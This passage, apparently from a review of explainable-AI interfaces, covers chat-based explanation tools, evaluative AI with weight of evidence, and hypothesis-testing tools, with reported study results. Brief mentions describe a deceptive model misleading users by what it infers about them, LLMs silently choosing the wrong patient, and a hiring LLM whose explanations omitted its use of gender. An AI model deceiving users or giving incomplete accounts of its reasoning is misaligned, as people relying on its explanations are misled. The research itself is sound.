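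The numbers should come from the function because the LLM has no other access to the permeability model. Without the function, the LLM could only guess at an attribution from what people generally write about peptides, which wouldn't help a chemist learn whether this model departs from the general view. Anyone can also rerun the function later to check the result.

Systems differ in how they turn a function's output into an answer. In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) have an LLM write the answer. On two small test sets, 93.6% and 91.5% of its answers preserved what the function had returned. Nguyen and colleagues stress that this checks the answers only against the function's output, not against the model.

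*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes the Explainability Assistant, a stricter design in which the LLM never sees the results. The LLM writes a sentence about what it is going to do, and ordinary code puts the results into a template that a person wrote in advance. The LLM therefore can't misquote a number, and patient records stay on the hospital's own computers. A laboratory with unpublished compounds might want the same protection, though the chemist's questions would still go to the LLM's provider. But because the LLM never sees the results, it can't interpret them or answer a question about "the second feature in that list".

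With either design, the LLM can still choose the wrong function and give the user a correct answer to a different question. Barbu and colleagues tested six LLMs on 343 requests about a heart-disease model. The LLMs chose both the right functions and the right inputs for 72% to 90% of requests, depending on the LLM. When the user forgot to say which patient they meant, two of the LLMs sometimes picked patient 0 or patient 1 without mentioning it, so the user would see a genuine SHAP table for the wrong person. The Explainability Assistant lists the functions it has called next to each answer, so an attentive user could notice such mistakes.

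### TalkToModel and the demand for dialogue

Interviews with practitioners suggested strong demand for conversational interfaces. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors who also did research and 12 policy researchers, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. When asked what would make explanations more useful, 24 of the 26 brought up some form of interactive dialogue. Many imagined questioning a model as they would question a colleague about a diagnosis. Twenty-four wanted to be told how accurate each explanation was. Seventeen wanted the system to choose the explanation method, understandably, since only 11 of the 26 understood the technical details of LIME and none understood those of any other method. The interviews couldn't show whether dialogue would help.

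Some of the same researchers built one of the first general systems, TalkToModel. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022, *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*) trained a language model to translate questions into a small command language. For example, "What if BMI were 10 higher for patients over 30?" becomes a filter on age, a change to BMI and a new prediction. As the model translated, the software blocked any word that would break the command language's grammar, so every command could run, even if it was the wrong one. The best version translated 76.8% of test questions about a diabetes dataset exactly right, but only 51.2% of those that needed combinations of commands that weren't in its training data. TalkToModel wrote its answers by filling in templates, because the researchers didn't want a language model to add invented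 content.

TalkToModel also chose the explanation method. It ran KernelSHAP and four versions of LIME, then tested each method's ranking of the features by adding a little random noise to the top-ranked ones and measuring

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|f(x)-f(x+\epsilon_n\odot m)\big|$$

where $f(x)$ is the original prediction, $\epsilon_n$ is the noise in trial $n$, and $m$ restricts the noise to the chosen features. A ranking did well if noise on its top features changed the prediction a lot. This is convenient for the user, but it picks a winner even when two methods disagree because they answer different questions. For the cloud at −35 degrees, where a small change in temperature makes no difference, the noise test would count against SHAP even if the user wanted to know why the prediction was above average.

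In a study with 45 healthcare workers, most of whom knew almost nothing about machine learning, participants used TalkToModel for some questions and a popular dashboard for others. With TalkToModel they answered 86% of the questions and got 92% of those right. With the dashboard they answered 75% and got 66% of those right. The 13 participants with machine-learning training got every question they completed right with TalkToModel, compared with 62.5% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

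The questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient, all had a definite answer that either interface could supply. Nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that took several clicks to answer, both about the top features for a single prediction. The study therefore shows that people find answers more easily by asking for them, which is a modest benefit. One of the machine-learning professionals would "almost always rather look at the data" themselves than get an answer in seconds, and many scientists would probably agree.

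Newer LLMs are much better at interpreting users' questions. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the conversational part of TalkToModel with an LLM that calls functions, keeping the same model and explanations. The accuracy of 30 lay users rose from 59.0% to 92.1%, and they needed half as many messages per correct answer. Such scores depend heavily on which questions the researchers choose. The original TalkToModel did far worse here than in its developers' study, probably in part because some of the new questions took several turns to answer.

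### Chat against dashboard

Two studies from 2026 compared the Explainability Assistant, a chat interface, with a dashboard that offered the same model and explanation methods. In *Explainability Assistant*, Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026) recruited three energy specialists with 10 to 20 years of experience. The model forecast a building's hourly electricity use from indoor temperature, outdoor temperature and earlier use. Each specialist answered five questions with each interface. Together they got 14 of 15 answers right with the dashboard and all 15 with the chat. All three gave the chat the highest rating when asked whether they would use it again.

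But all three also used the dashboard first, so they had already practised the same kinds of question on the same model. As Krjutškov and colleagues acknowledge, this could explain both the extra correct answer and some of the enthusiasm.

Barbu and colleagues varied the order in their healthcare study, but they had to exclude five of their ten participants, whose questionnaires showed signs of AI-generated answers or other dishonest participation for the payment. The remaining five, who were health professionals and students, asked questions about a decision tree that predicts heart disease from 13 measurements.

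The chat and the dashboard differed most clearly on the question of which feature contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five participants correctly named resting blood pressure when using the chat, but all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients when using the dashboard. They confused the two because the dashboard shows the ranking for all patients close to the one for the individual, whereas the chat returned only the individual's ranking.

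The chat also caused confusion about which model made the predictions. When asked what kind of model it was, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the LLM that ran the conversation. Someone who believes this will judge the reliability of the wrong model. A chemist could easily make the same mistake, since an LLM that writes knowledgeably about membranes may be reporting the output of a permeability model trained on a few thousand peptides.

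Participants found the chat easier to use and clearer, typically by two points on a five-point scale, but trusted the two interfaces about equally. The participant with the most clinical experience rated them the same throughout. Barbu and colleagues interviewed three of the five participants, and all three wanted both interfaces in one tool. Combining them seems right even though the sample is small, because a chart gives an overview that would take dozens of questions to assemble, but users can find a single fact faster by asking than by clicking through tabs.

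Studies of whether conversation helps people judge a model are less encouraging. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained a model of bicycle rentals on too little data, so that it had visible faults, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. All 42 participants saw charts of the model. Some could also question an LLM assistant, while the others had a fixed page of questions and answers. The researchers then took the help away and tested everyone. Both groups predicted rentals better than the model did, with an average error of 99 bicycles against the model's 121, but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, understanding of the model or ability to find its faults. The study was small and participants made only modest use of the help, so it can't rule out a benefit.

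In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) found that a conversational interface improved users' understanding and raised their trust compared with a dashboard. Users of both interfaces relied on the AI too much, and LLM-powered conversation made this over-reliance worse.

### Questions the explanation on screen can't answer

A chat system can answer every question correctly and still leave its user with a false belief about the chart they started with. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning to investigate how such beliefs arise. The interviews used a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit based on six features, such as the share of payments made on time. Applicants needed a score of 50, and Alex, the applicant in the interviews, had 31.

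The nine participants saw a chart of SHAP values, a counterfactual explanation and a set of ICE curves, one at a time. For each, they answered four questions using only that explanation. No single explanation contains the answers to all four. The table shows how many participants answered a question from an explanation that didn't contain the answer.

| Question | SHAP chart | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
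|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact on the score? | can answer | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Did this feature's current value raise or lower the score? | can answer | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Would increasing this feature raise the score? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | can answer |
| What change would bring the score to 50? | 3 of 9 | can answer | can answer |

Participants generally interpreted correctly what each explanation showed. When an explanation didn't contain the information needed to answer a question, they rarely said so and instead reasoned from an assumption about how the explanation worked. For example, all nine judged a feature's importance from the steepness or shape of its ICE curve.

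That sounds reasonable, but a simple case shows why it fails. If a model just adds up straight-line effects, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=b_j\,(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$$

where $b_j$ is the slope of the ICE line, $x_j$ is the applicant's value and $\bar{x}_j$ is the average. Suppose each percentage point of on-time payments adds 2 points to the score, and Alex pays 90% of bills on time, which is exactly average. The line is steep, but the contribution is zero. Suppose also that each percentage point of credit used takes off 0.3 points, and Alex has used 90% of the available credit, compared with an average of 40%. This line is much flatter, yet it costs Alex 15 points.

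Inferring the effect of a change from a SHAP value can fail when the ICE curve bends. If temperature has a negative attribution for a plant at some site, the site may be too cold or too warm for the plant, according to the model. The attribution could be the same in both cases, but warming would raise the prediction in the first case and lower it in the second.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky*, a term from software engineering. A chart hides the details of how the software made it, which causes problems only when someone asks a question whose answer depends on those details.

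The interviewers then showed all three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions but didn't reliably help. Participants tended to pick the explanation they liked best and use it for everything. One had used the ICE curves to rank the features, and when the SHAP chart seemed to agree, took this as confirmation that the curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP chart and ignored it.

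Next, participants tried an ordinary chat system, which matched each question to an explanation that could answer it. They got the right information but often held on to their mistaken beliefs. One participant read the SHAP values and still insisted on using the ICE curves to rank the features; nothing in the chat had explained what was wrong with doing so.

### Four steps to a corrected reading

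Educational research has found that a text which states a misconception, explains why it is wrong and gives the right answer tends to change people's minds more effectively than the right answer alone. The Explanation Navigator applies this approach to charts.

Suppose a user looking at an ICE curve asks which feature matters most. An LLM first identifies what the user needs, which here is a ranking of the features for this applicant. It then checks the scope of the explanation on screen by consulting the researchers' entry on ICE curves. The entry covers what the curves are for, how the software makes them and what they can't show, along with mistakes that came up in the interviews.

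Since an ICE curve can't rank features, the system discloses this limit. It tells the user that the curve comes from changing one feature while holding the others fixed, so it shows how the score would respond but not how much the feature contributed to the current score. The system discloses only the limit that matters for this question, so the user doesn't have to search a long list for the part that applies. It then routes the user to a suitable explanation, in this case a SHAP chart, and explains why the chart fits the question. The ICE curve stays on screen for comparison. When the original explanation can answer the question, the system answers it without disclosing a limit or routing the user elsewhere.

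As in other systems, ordinary code computes the explanations. The LLM's choice of function is again a weak point. Xuan and colleagues checked 100 of the 1,251 questions that users of the full system asked in the trial, and the LLM had chosen an appropriate function for 83 of them.

### The trial

Xuan and colleagues tested the system online with 316 people. Each participant saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves, in one of three conditions. One group had only the chart and a short note about it, another could chat with a version of the system that disclosed limits but didn't route users to other explanations, and the third had the full system. People in the two chat groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. The researchers then removed the chat and asked everyone ten questions about two new applicants.

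Four of the ten questions had an answer in the chart. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation", which was an option for every question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | No chat | Limit disclosed | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SHAP chart**, all questions | 49.3 | 61.5 | 76.0 |
| **SHAP chart**, out of scope | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
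| **ICE curves**, all questions | 40.1 | 49.2 | 72.0 |
| **ICE curves**, out of scope | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |

Without the chat, people who saw ICE curves recognised unanswerable questions less than a fifth of the time, which is probably worse than chance. Disclosing the limit roughly doubled that rate, and the full system nearly doubled it again. But people still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions minutes after using the full system.

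The gains don't come from people simply answering "cannot tell" to everything, because they also did better on questions the chart could answer. With SHAP charts, accuracy on those rose from 67.6% to 79.2% with disclosure and 80.4% with the full system. (These figures don't quite fit the overall ones. Weighting the two kinds of question four to six gives about 44% for no chat and 72% for the full system, instead of 49.3% and 76.0%. The order of the three conditions is the same either way.)

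The comparison with the no-chat groups somewhat overstates the system's benefit. Chat participants received instructions to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, along with suggested questions for doing so. They also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. A written page on the limits of each chart, with a few practice questions, might have produced part of the same gain, but the trial didn't test one.

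The comparison between the two chat groups is fairer, since both had the same instructions and spent about the same time. People using the full system scored 16 points higher on out-of-scope questions about SHAP charts and 26 points higher on those about ICE curves. Seeing an explanation that does answer the question apparently makes it clearer why the original one doesn't. It also makes people more receptive to hearing about the original's limits. People who learned only about the limits of the SHAP chart rated it as less detailed than people without the chat did, but those with the full system didn't.

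### From credit scores to science

The trial tested mostly non-technical people on a credit-scoring task, and Xuan and colleagues call for studies with experts. Some of the results should carry over to experts. The steepness of an ICE curve is a poor guide to a feature's importance whether the model is about loans, peptides or clouds, and training in chemistry or meteorology would not reveal this. The data scientists who missed most of the planted problems in their charts show that technical training is not always enough.

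The size of the benefit is much harder to predict. Scientists have more practice than most people in saying that the evidence doesn't settle a question, so they may start from a higher level. They may also ask harder questions. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) found that an LLM interface worked better than a template-based one for lay people solving a planning problem. It suggests that domain experts would ask more complex questions and make more use of the LLM, but didn't test this.

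A more basic difference is that the credit questions were all about the model. Alex wants to know what would raise the score, which decides the application. But a chemist who asks "Would methylating this nitrogen help?" is asking about the real peptide, and a higher prediction for the edited molecule would show only that the edit raises the model's prediction.

The four steps could handle this with some additions. The system would have to detect whether a question is about the model or about nature, and its entries would have to cover the data as well as the methods. For the alpine plant model, the entry on ICE curves should include a warning that a curve for temperature alone describes places that don't exist in the region. The last step would sometimes have to direct the user outside the software. If the ecologist asks whether the plant would survive a warmer climate, no explanation of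 the model contains the answer, and the most useful reply would be to suggest the cold valley or a transplant experiment.

### A model that teaches its user

The Explanation Navigator responds to signs of misunderstanding in a user's questions, but it waits for the user to ask. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes *agentic interpretability*, in which a model takes the initiative in teaching its user over many turns. The model tracks what the user knows and misunderstands to decide what to explain next, and the user in turn comes to understand the model better. Unlike in the systems above, the LLM explains itself. The Explainability Assistant's LLM, for example, only passes on questions about another model.

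Kim and colleagues give hypothetical examples, one of which builds on real work. Researchers had previously taught chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any human. The example imagines a version of AlphaZero that can converse. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and generate puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone. To test whether the teaching worked, researchers could show the player new positions and ask whether the program's idea applies to them.

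The same test would suit scientists. After a session with a permeability model, a chemist could predict which of 20 unseen edits the model will score higher, then run the model on them to check. This measures the chemist's understanding of the model more directly than asking whether the session was helpful, but it doesn't test whether the model is right about real membranes.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation tailored to one person may be incomplete, because it covers what seems useful to that person and can miss important behaviour. The approach also depends on a cooperative model, since a deceptive one could use what it infers about the user to mislead them. For high-stakes safety work, Kim and colleagues therefore recommend methods that inspect a model's internals directly. They also suggest that researchers might question a model while altering its internals, and look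 for contradictions between its answers and what the alterations reveal.

Even an honest model may be unable to explain its own behavior accurately. The LLM that chose between candidates for a nursing job partly by gender never mentioned gender in its explanations. Kim and colleagues hope that a person and a model can work out the reasons for such behavior together by trying hypothetical cases and looking at the results, but so far this is only a hope. A scientific model such as the weather model Aurora can't converse, so an LLM would have to teach people about it, using function calls to get the facts.

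Tracking the user is also risky, particularly in science, because a tutor that adapts to what a chemist already believes could leave out a result that seems too strange to be helpful. LLMs that write narratives already tend to correct surprising effects, and information about what the reader expects would give them more basis for doing so. It would be safer to use that information to present first the results the chemist is least likely to expect.

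The user's replies also shape the explanation, which makes it hard to evaluate or repeat. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that two people can interpret the same model differently just because they took different paths through the conversation. Kim and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that others can examine. If the answers came from function calls, a scientist could also save each call with its inputs and output. A colleague who couldn't repeat the conversation could still rerun the calls to check whether they support the scientist's conclusions.

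## Showing evidence for and against a user's hypothesis

Scientists often start with a hypothesis, whereas most explanation interfaces start with a model's prediction and leave the user to ask about it. An ecologist who suspects that cold keeps a plant off a mountainside wants to see the evidence for and against that idea, and may not much care why a model gave one site a score of 0.30.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls the usual design, in which the software recommends an answer and then justifies it, *recommendation-driven*. Miller's alternative, *evaluative AI*, may narrow down the options but doesn't recommend one. The user picks a hypothesis, and the software shows evidence for and against it. The user can then examine a rival hypothesis in the same way.

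Miller sketches how this might work for skin lesions, with seven possible diagnoses on screen and three highlighted as likely. If a doctor clicks on basal cell carcinoma, the software lists the lesion's colour, position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. A recommendation-driven tool would instead name one diagnosis and give reasons for it. Even if the doctor could ask why another diagnosis was not recommended, the tool would only compare that diagnosis with the recommended one.

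### Why start with the user's idea?

Miller's case rests partly on experiments in which people accepted wrong recommendations and rejected right ones. Explanations often did little to help, apparently because many people barely engaged with them. In one set of experiments, making people commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked that design least.

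Miller thinks recommendations disrupt the way people reason. When something surprises them, people use *abduction*. They guess at possible causes, look for evidence for and against each, tentatively settle on one, and reconsider if they learn something new. A doctor who sees a lesion, for example, guesses at diseases that could have caused it. A software recommendation gives the doctor a second thing to explain, and an explanation of the recommendation helps only indirectly to explain the lesion.

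The *data/frame theory*, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues based on studies of expert decision makers, describes this kind of sensemaking in more detail. A frame is a person's current account of how something works, and data are observations and the inferences drawn from them. People use their frame to decide what data to look for, then adjust it in response to what they find. An ecologist who thinks cold limits a plant will look up frost records, while one who suspects grazing will look for droppings. Experts typically use intuition to pick out a few likely frames, then examine them one at a time.

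Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who jumped to a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first diagnosis did poorly, and those who stayed open to every option did not do much better. An interface can therefore let a scientist start with a favourite hypothesis, as long as it also shows the evidence against it.

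Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that come up rarely and leave time to think. Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting an answer.

### How much each finding counts

A list of pros and cons doesn't show how much each item should count. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, measure this with the *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis $h$ and a finding $e$, it is

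$$\text{woe}(h:e)=\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not } h)}$$

A finding's weight is positive if the finding is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. By Bayes' rule, the weight is the amount the finding adds to the hypothesis's log odds.

Suppose one in five of a laboratory's peptides crosses the cell membrane, so the odds that a new one will are 1 to 4. The new peptide has a methylated backbone nitrogen, which is three times as common among peptides that cross as among those that don't. It also has a high mass, which is half as common among those that cross. If the two findings are *conditionally independent*, meaning that they are unrelated within each of the two groups of peptides, their ratios multiply:

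$$\frac{1}{4}\times 3\times 0.5=0.375$$

Odds of 0.375 correspond to a probability of 0.375/1.375, or about 27%. In natural logarithms, the two weights are +1.10 and −0.69. Their sum, +0.41, raises the log odds from −1.39 to −0.98.

On balance the evidence favours the hypothesis, but the peptide probably still won't cross, because most peptides don't. A chart of only the weights of evidence for and against wouldn't show this, so an interface also needs to show the starting odds. Users may still find these odds hard to interpret. When Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who had tried their tool, most had used it to answer questions successfully, but some struggled with prior probabilities.

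Adding up weights counts the same evidence more than once when findings overlap. Suppose the chemist's two findings are the methylated nitrogen and a low number of exposed nitrogen–hydrogen groups, each three times as common among peptides that cross. Methylating a nitrogen removes one of those groups, so the findings are related. If the two always occur together, the second adds no evidence, and the correct odds are 0.75, or a 43% probability. Multiplying by both ratios would instead give odds of 2.25, or 69%.

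To avoid this double counting, the software has to weigh the second finding in light of the first:

$$\log\frac{P(e_1\mid h)}{P(e_1\mid \text{not } h)}+\log\frac{P(e_2\mid e_1,h)}{P(e_2\mid e_1,\text{not } h)}$$

If $e_2$ always accompanies $e_1$, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1 and the second term is zero. The total is correct, but the formula assigns all the weight to whichever finding comes first. Shapley values avoid this by averaging over every order. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use this formula and also allow related features to share a single weight, which seems easier to read. Either way, the software must estimate how often findings occur together, which takes more data than counting each one separately.

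### Finding evidence in an image

*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents *EvaSkan*, a web tool for skin-cancer diagnosis. It extracts findings from a photograph using a neural network trained on close-up images of lesions. One version sorts the network's internal features into eight recurring visual patterns, which are numbered rather than named. The other looks for 12 named concepts, such as irregular streaks or a blue-whitish veil, each learned from 50 images that contain the concept and 50 that don't. In both versions, a weight-of-evidence model replaces the network's final layer and converts the patterns or concepts found in an image into weights for and against each of seven diagnoses.

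In EvaSkan, the user uploads an image and selects a diagnosis. For each concept, the tool outlines the relevant part of the image, displays five training images with the same concept, and shows how strongly the concept counts for or against the chosen diagnosis. In the version without concept names, these examples are the only clue to what "Feature 3" might be.

Replacing the final layer had little effect on accuracy, measured by F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. On 140 test images, the best of three networks scored 80.3 before the change, 80.6 with the unnamed concepts and 79.5 with the named ones. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which was five or six points.

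The weights are less trustworthy than the accuracy suggests, because the method treats the concepts as independent within each diagnosis. *Domain 2*, a protocol for a user study of both designs on skin lesions, lists seven concepts. Two are called "irregular pigmentation" and a third "dark irregular pigmentation", so the method could count a lesion's uneven colour three times. The seventh concept is hair, which isn't a symptom, but the method would count it as evidence for a disease if hairs happened to be more common in that disease's training images.

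Le and colleagues trained the tool on 1,000 images of each diagnosis, so all seven start out equally likely. In a clinic, harmless moles far outnumber melanomas, and the doctor would have to allow for that. Le and colleagues left the evaluation by skin specialists to later work.

### Two experiments that disagree

Le, Miller and two colleagues had more encouraging results with lay people in another 2024 paper, *Towards the New XAI*. They compared evaluative AI with a recommendation-driven design and with one that gave explanations but no recommendation. Evaluative AI led to better decisions and less over-reliance, and didn't slow people down. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, then ran an experiment and found no such benefit, though the two studies differ in many ways.

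| | *Towards the New XAI* | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Is a house's price low, medium or high? | Is a person's income above the median? |
| Features per case | 6 | 20 |
| Cases per participant | 12 | 4 |
| Format of the evidence | bar charts | bar charts and text |
| Evidence at the start | some visible | all hidden until the user clicks |
| Group without AI | no | yes |
| Effect on decisions | better | no significant difference |

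Kornowicz analysed the answers of 375 people in Germany, each randomly assigned to one of five groups. Participants estimated the probability that each person's income was above the median, and earned up to £6 extra for accuracy. Kornowicz measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the estimated probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

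| Group | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence shown at once | 0.185 | 56 |
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 52 |

Evaluative AI had the worst average, but the differences between groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.154). In the evaluative group, 63% of participants opened the evidence on both sides in every round. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 personal characteristics, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group. Kornowicz suspects that people were leaving some of the thinking to the software.

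Participants had little room to improve. The AI, a simple logistic regression, scored 0.178 on these cases, so a participant without help would have improved by only about 0.02 by copying it exactly. Scores within each group varied by around 0.1, partly because each participant judged only four people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

The choice of hypothesis also made less difference in this task. With only two possible answers, any evidence for a high income is evidence against a low one. Kornowicz used SHAP values as the evidence, with positive values on one side and negative values on the other, so the display was much like an ordinary attribution chart without the prediction. With three price ranges, a house might be too small for the top range and too new for the bottom one, so examining each range separately is more useful.

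Showing some evidence from the start probably helped too, since nobody had to decide whether to click to see it. Kornowicz points out that this could also have anchored people's judgements. The experiments changed too many things at once to tell which difference mattered most.

### What recommendations do to the threshold

In a newer trial, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) examined the kinds of error people make. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words, including misleading ones, and asked whether a certain theme was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group worked alone. Three groups saw the AI's recommendation, one with nothing else, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

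Accuracy was about the same in all five groups. To look beyond it, Benk and Miller used *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people tell real themes from false ones from how much evidence they need before they answer yes. The second quantity, the threshold, is

$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[Z(H)+Z(F)\big]$$

where $H$ is the share of real themes that a person accepts, $F$ is the share of false ones, and $Z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A threshold of zero is neutral, and a higher one means that the person is slower to say yes.

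A recommendation lowered people's threshold for accepting a theme by 0.19 compared with working alone, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 16% of false ones would accept 63% and 26% if their threshold fell by 0.34 and their ability to tell real themes from false ones stayed the same. With equal numbers of real and false themes, their accuracy would rise only from 67% to 69%, but they would make many more false discoveries.

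People who explored the evidence without a recommendation lowered their threshold by only 0.09, which could be chance. They improved most at telling real themes from false ones between the training and test rounds, but took longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. People who had both a recommendation and the tools for exploring other interpretations lowered their threshold by 0.21, so the tools didn't undo the recommendation's effect. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a similar pattern in research on clinicians, who were more likely to defer to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before making up their own minds.

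The shift that Benk and Miller call a hidden bias isn't always harmful. Their participants started very reluctant to say yes, with a baseline threshold of 1.16, so a lower threshold was closer to neutral. The advantage over a plain recommendation is uncertain, because the difference between shifts of 0.09 and 0.19 could be chance. The contrast with a recommendation plus an explanation is much clearer, and it is more relevant to a scientist screening thousands of candidate findings, since explanation interfaces usually show both.

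People do use evidence when it is easy to reach and worth reading. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) put source documents next to each claim and the AI's verdict on it. About two thirds of participants opened every document, and almost all opened at least one for each claim. That two-thirds figure is close to Kornowicz's 63%, which suggests that a lack of clicks wasn't the main reason the two studies' results differed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which also reports on this work, found that people relied less on the AI's advice when they used the evidence. A source document can show that the AI is wrong, but Kornowicz's bars came from the same model as the hidden prediction, so they could show only what had influenced that prediction.

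### Testing a hypothesis about the model

A user's hypothesis may also be about the model itself. For example, an ecologist might suspect that a model of where a plant grows would do better if it knew the type of soil. Wang, Alexander and colleagues (2020), in *HypoML*, present a tool that tests such hypotheses by experiment. The user trains one model on the original data plus the extra information, and another on the original data plus random noise. Each model then makes predictions for the same test cases twice, once with the extra information and once without. The accuracies might look like this:

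| | Tested without soil data | Tested with soil data |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without soil data** | 80% | 80% |
| **Trained with soil data** | 71% | 88% |

Soil data raised the accuracy from 80% to 88%, so they are useful. The model trained with soil data depends on them, because its accuracy drops to 71% without them. That is lower than the 80% reached by the model trained without soil data, so the model trained with them failed to learn some of what it could have learned from the original data. The two figures in the top row should match, because a model that never trained on soil data does not use them. A difference could indicate a mistake in the set-up.

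HypoML compares all six pairs of results with paired t-tests, which check whether a difference is larger than chance variation among the test cases would explain. It then works out which of 12 hypotheses the tests support, reject or leave open. A diagram connects each conclusion to the tests and results behind it, so a user who doesn't remember the statistics can trace the reasoning.

The t-tests don't cover variation between training runs. If the ecologist trained both models again from different random starting points, 80% and 88% might become 83% and 85%. It would be safer to train several models of each kind. (Running many tests on the same data brings problems of its own.)

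In the alpine example, adding temperature to a model that already has altitude would barely change its accuracy. HypoML's list includes the hypothesis that the original model has already learned the concept. That would be true in a sense here, but it would not show whether the plant itself responds to temperature.

### When the right hypothesis isn't on the list

Doctors using EvaSkan choose from seven diagnoses that usually include the true one, but scientists have no such list. Suppose an ecologist considers two reasons why a plant is missing from high slopes, cold and thin air, when the real reason is snow that lies too late into spring. The ecologist then finds that the plant is also missing from a mild, low-lying hollow where snow lingers. If this finding has a 1% chance under the cold hypothesis and a 0.1% chance under the thin-air hypothesis, it favors cold by 10 to 1. An ecologist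 who started with even odds would now give cold a probability of 91%, although both hypotheses made the finding very unlikely.

An interface that shows only the weight of evidence would hide the problem, so it should also show how likely each finding is under every hypothesis and alert the user when all the probabilities are low. In terms of data/frame theory, the ecologist needs a new frame because the data fit neither of the current ones.

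*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible structure, in which users can add hypotheses and dispute the evidence. Hypotheses and findings form a network, and each can support or attack others. For example, "a hair crosses the lesion" could attack "the lesion has irregular streaks", which would weaken the case for melanoma. Every item starts with a weight between 0 and 1, and a formula adjusts it according to the strength of the item's supporters and attackers. The final strengths rank the hypotheses, but they aren't probabilities, and they depend on starting weights that someone has to choose. Someone still has to think of the missing hypothesis, though software can suggest candidates from a knowledge graph, a database of known relations. Yin and colleagues haven't tested the idea with users.

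Even when the list includes the right hypothesis, the evidence may be wrong because the model is wrong. Showing evidence for and against a hypothesis doesn't protect against this, since both come from the same model. For example, the alpine model that used only altitude might yield no evidence for temperature. Experts can be slow to notice such faults. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions.

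Scientists therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the model, and the weight of evidence makes it easy to add. If a transplant experiment's result is 20 times as likely under the temperature hypothesis as under the altitude hypothesis, the ecologist can multiply the odds favoring temperature by 20, whatever the model's charts show. An interface could also label each item as a measurement, a published result or a model's output, so the ecologist can see how strong the case would be without the model.

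## Building hypotheses from predictions and knowledge graphs

*Drug repurposing*, the search for new uses of existing drugs, usually starts with far too many candidate hypotheses. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) presents TxGNN, a model that covers 7,957 drugs and 17,080 diseases, or about 136 million pairs. The model can rank them all, but a laboratory can test only a handful. A high score also doesn't show how a drug might work, so researchers don't know which experiment to run. Some interfaces help them build a hypothesis about the mechanism using the facts the model was trained on.

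### A model that learns from a network of facts

TxGNN learns from a knowledge graph with 123,527 entities, or *nodes*, including drugs, genes, diseases and parts of the body. About 8 million labelled *edges* connect the nodes. Each edge represents a relation, such as the one between a drug and a protein it targets.

The model is a *graph neural network*, which represents each node as a list of numbers and updates the lists in rounds. In each round, the model averages the messages a node receives from its neighbours, separately for each type of relation, and adds the averages to the node's list. After a few rounds, a drug's list reflects the proteins it targets and the diseases that involve those proteins. The model then combines the lists of a drug and a disease into a probability that the drug treats the disease, and calculates a separate probability that the drug would be harmful.

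For 92% of the diseases, the graph contains no approved drug, and many rare diseases have few edges of any kind. TxGNN therefore mixes a disease's own list with those of similar diseases. The borrowed share is

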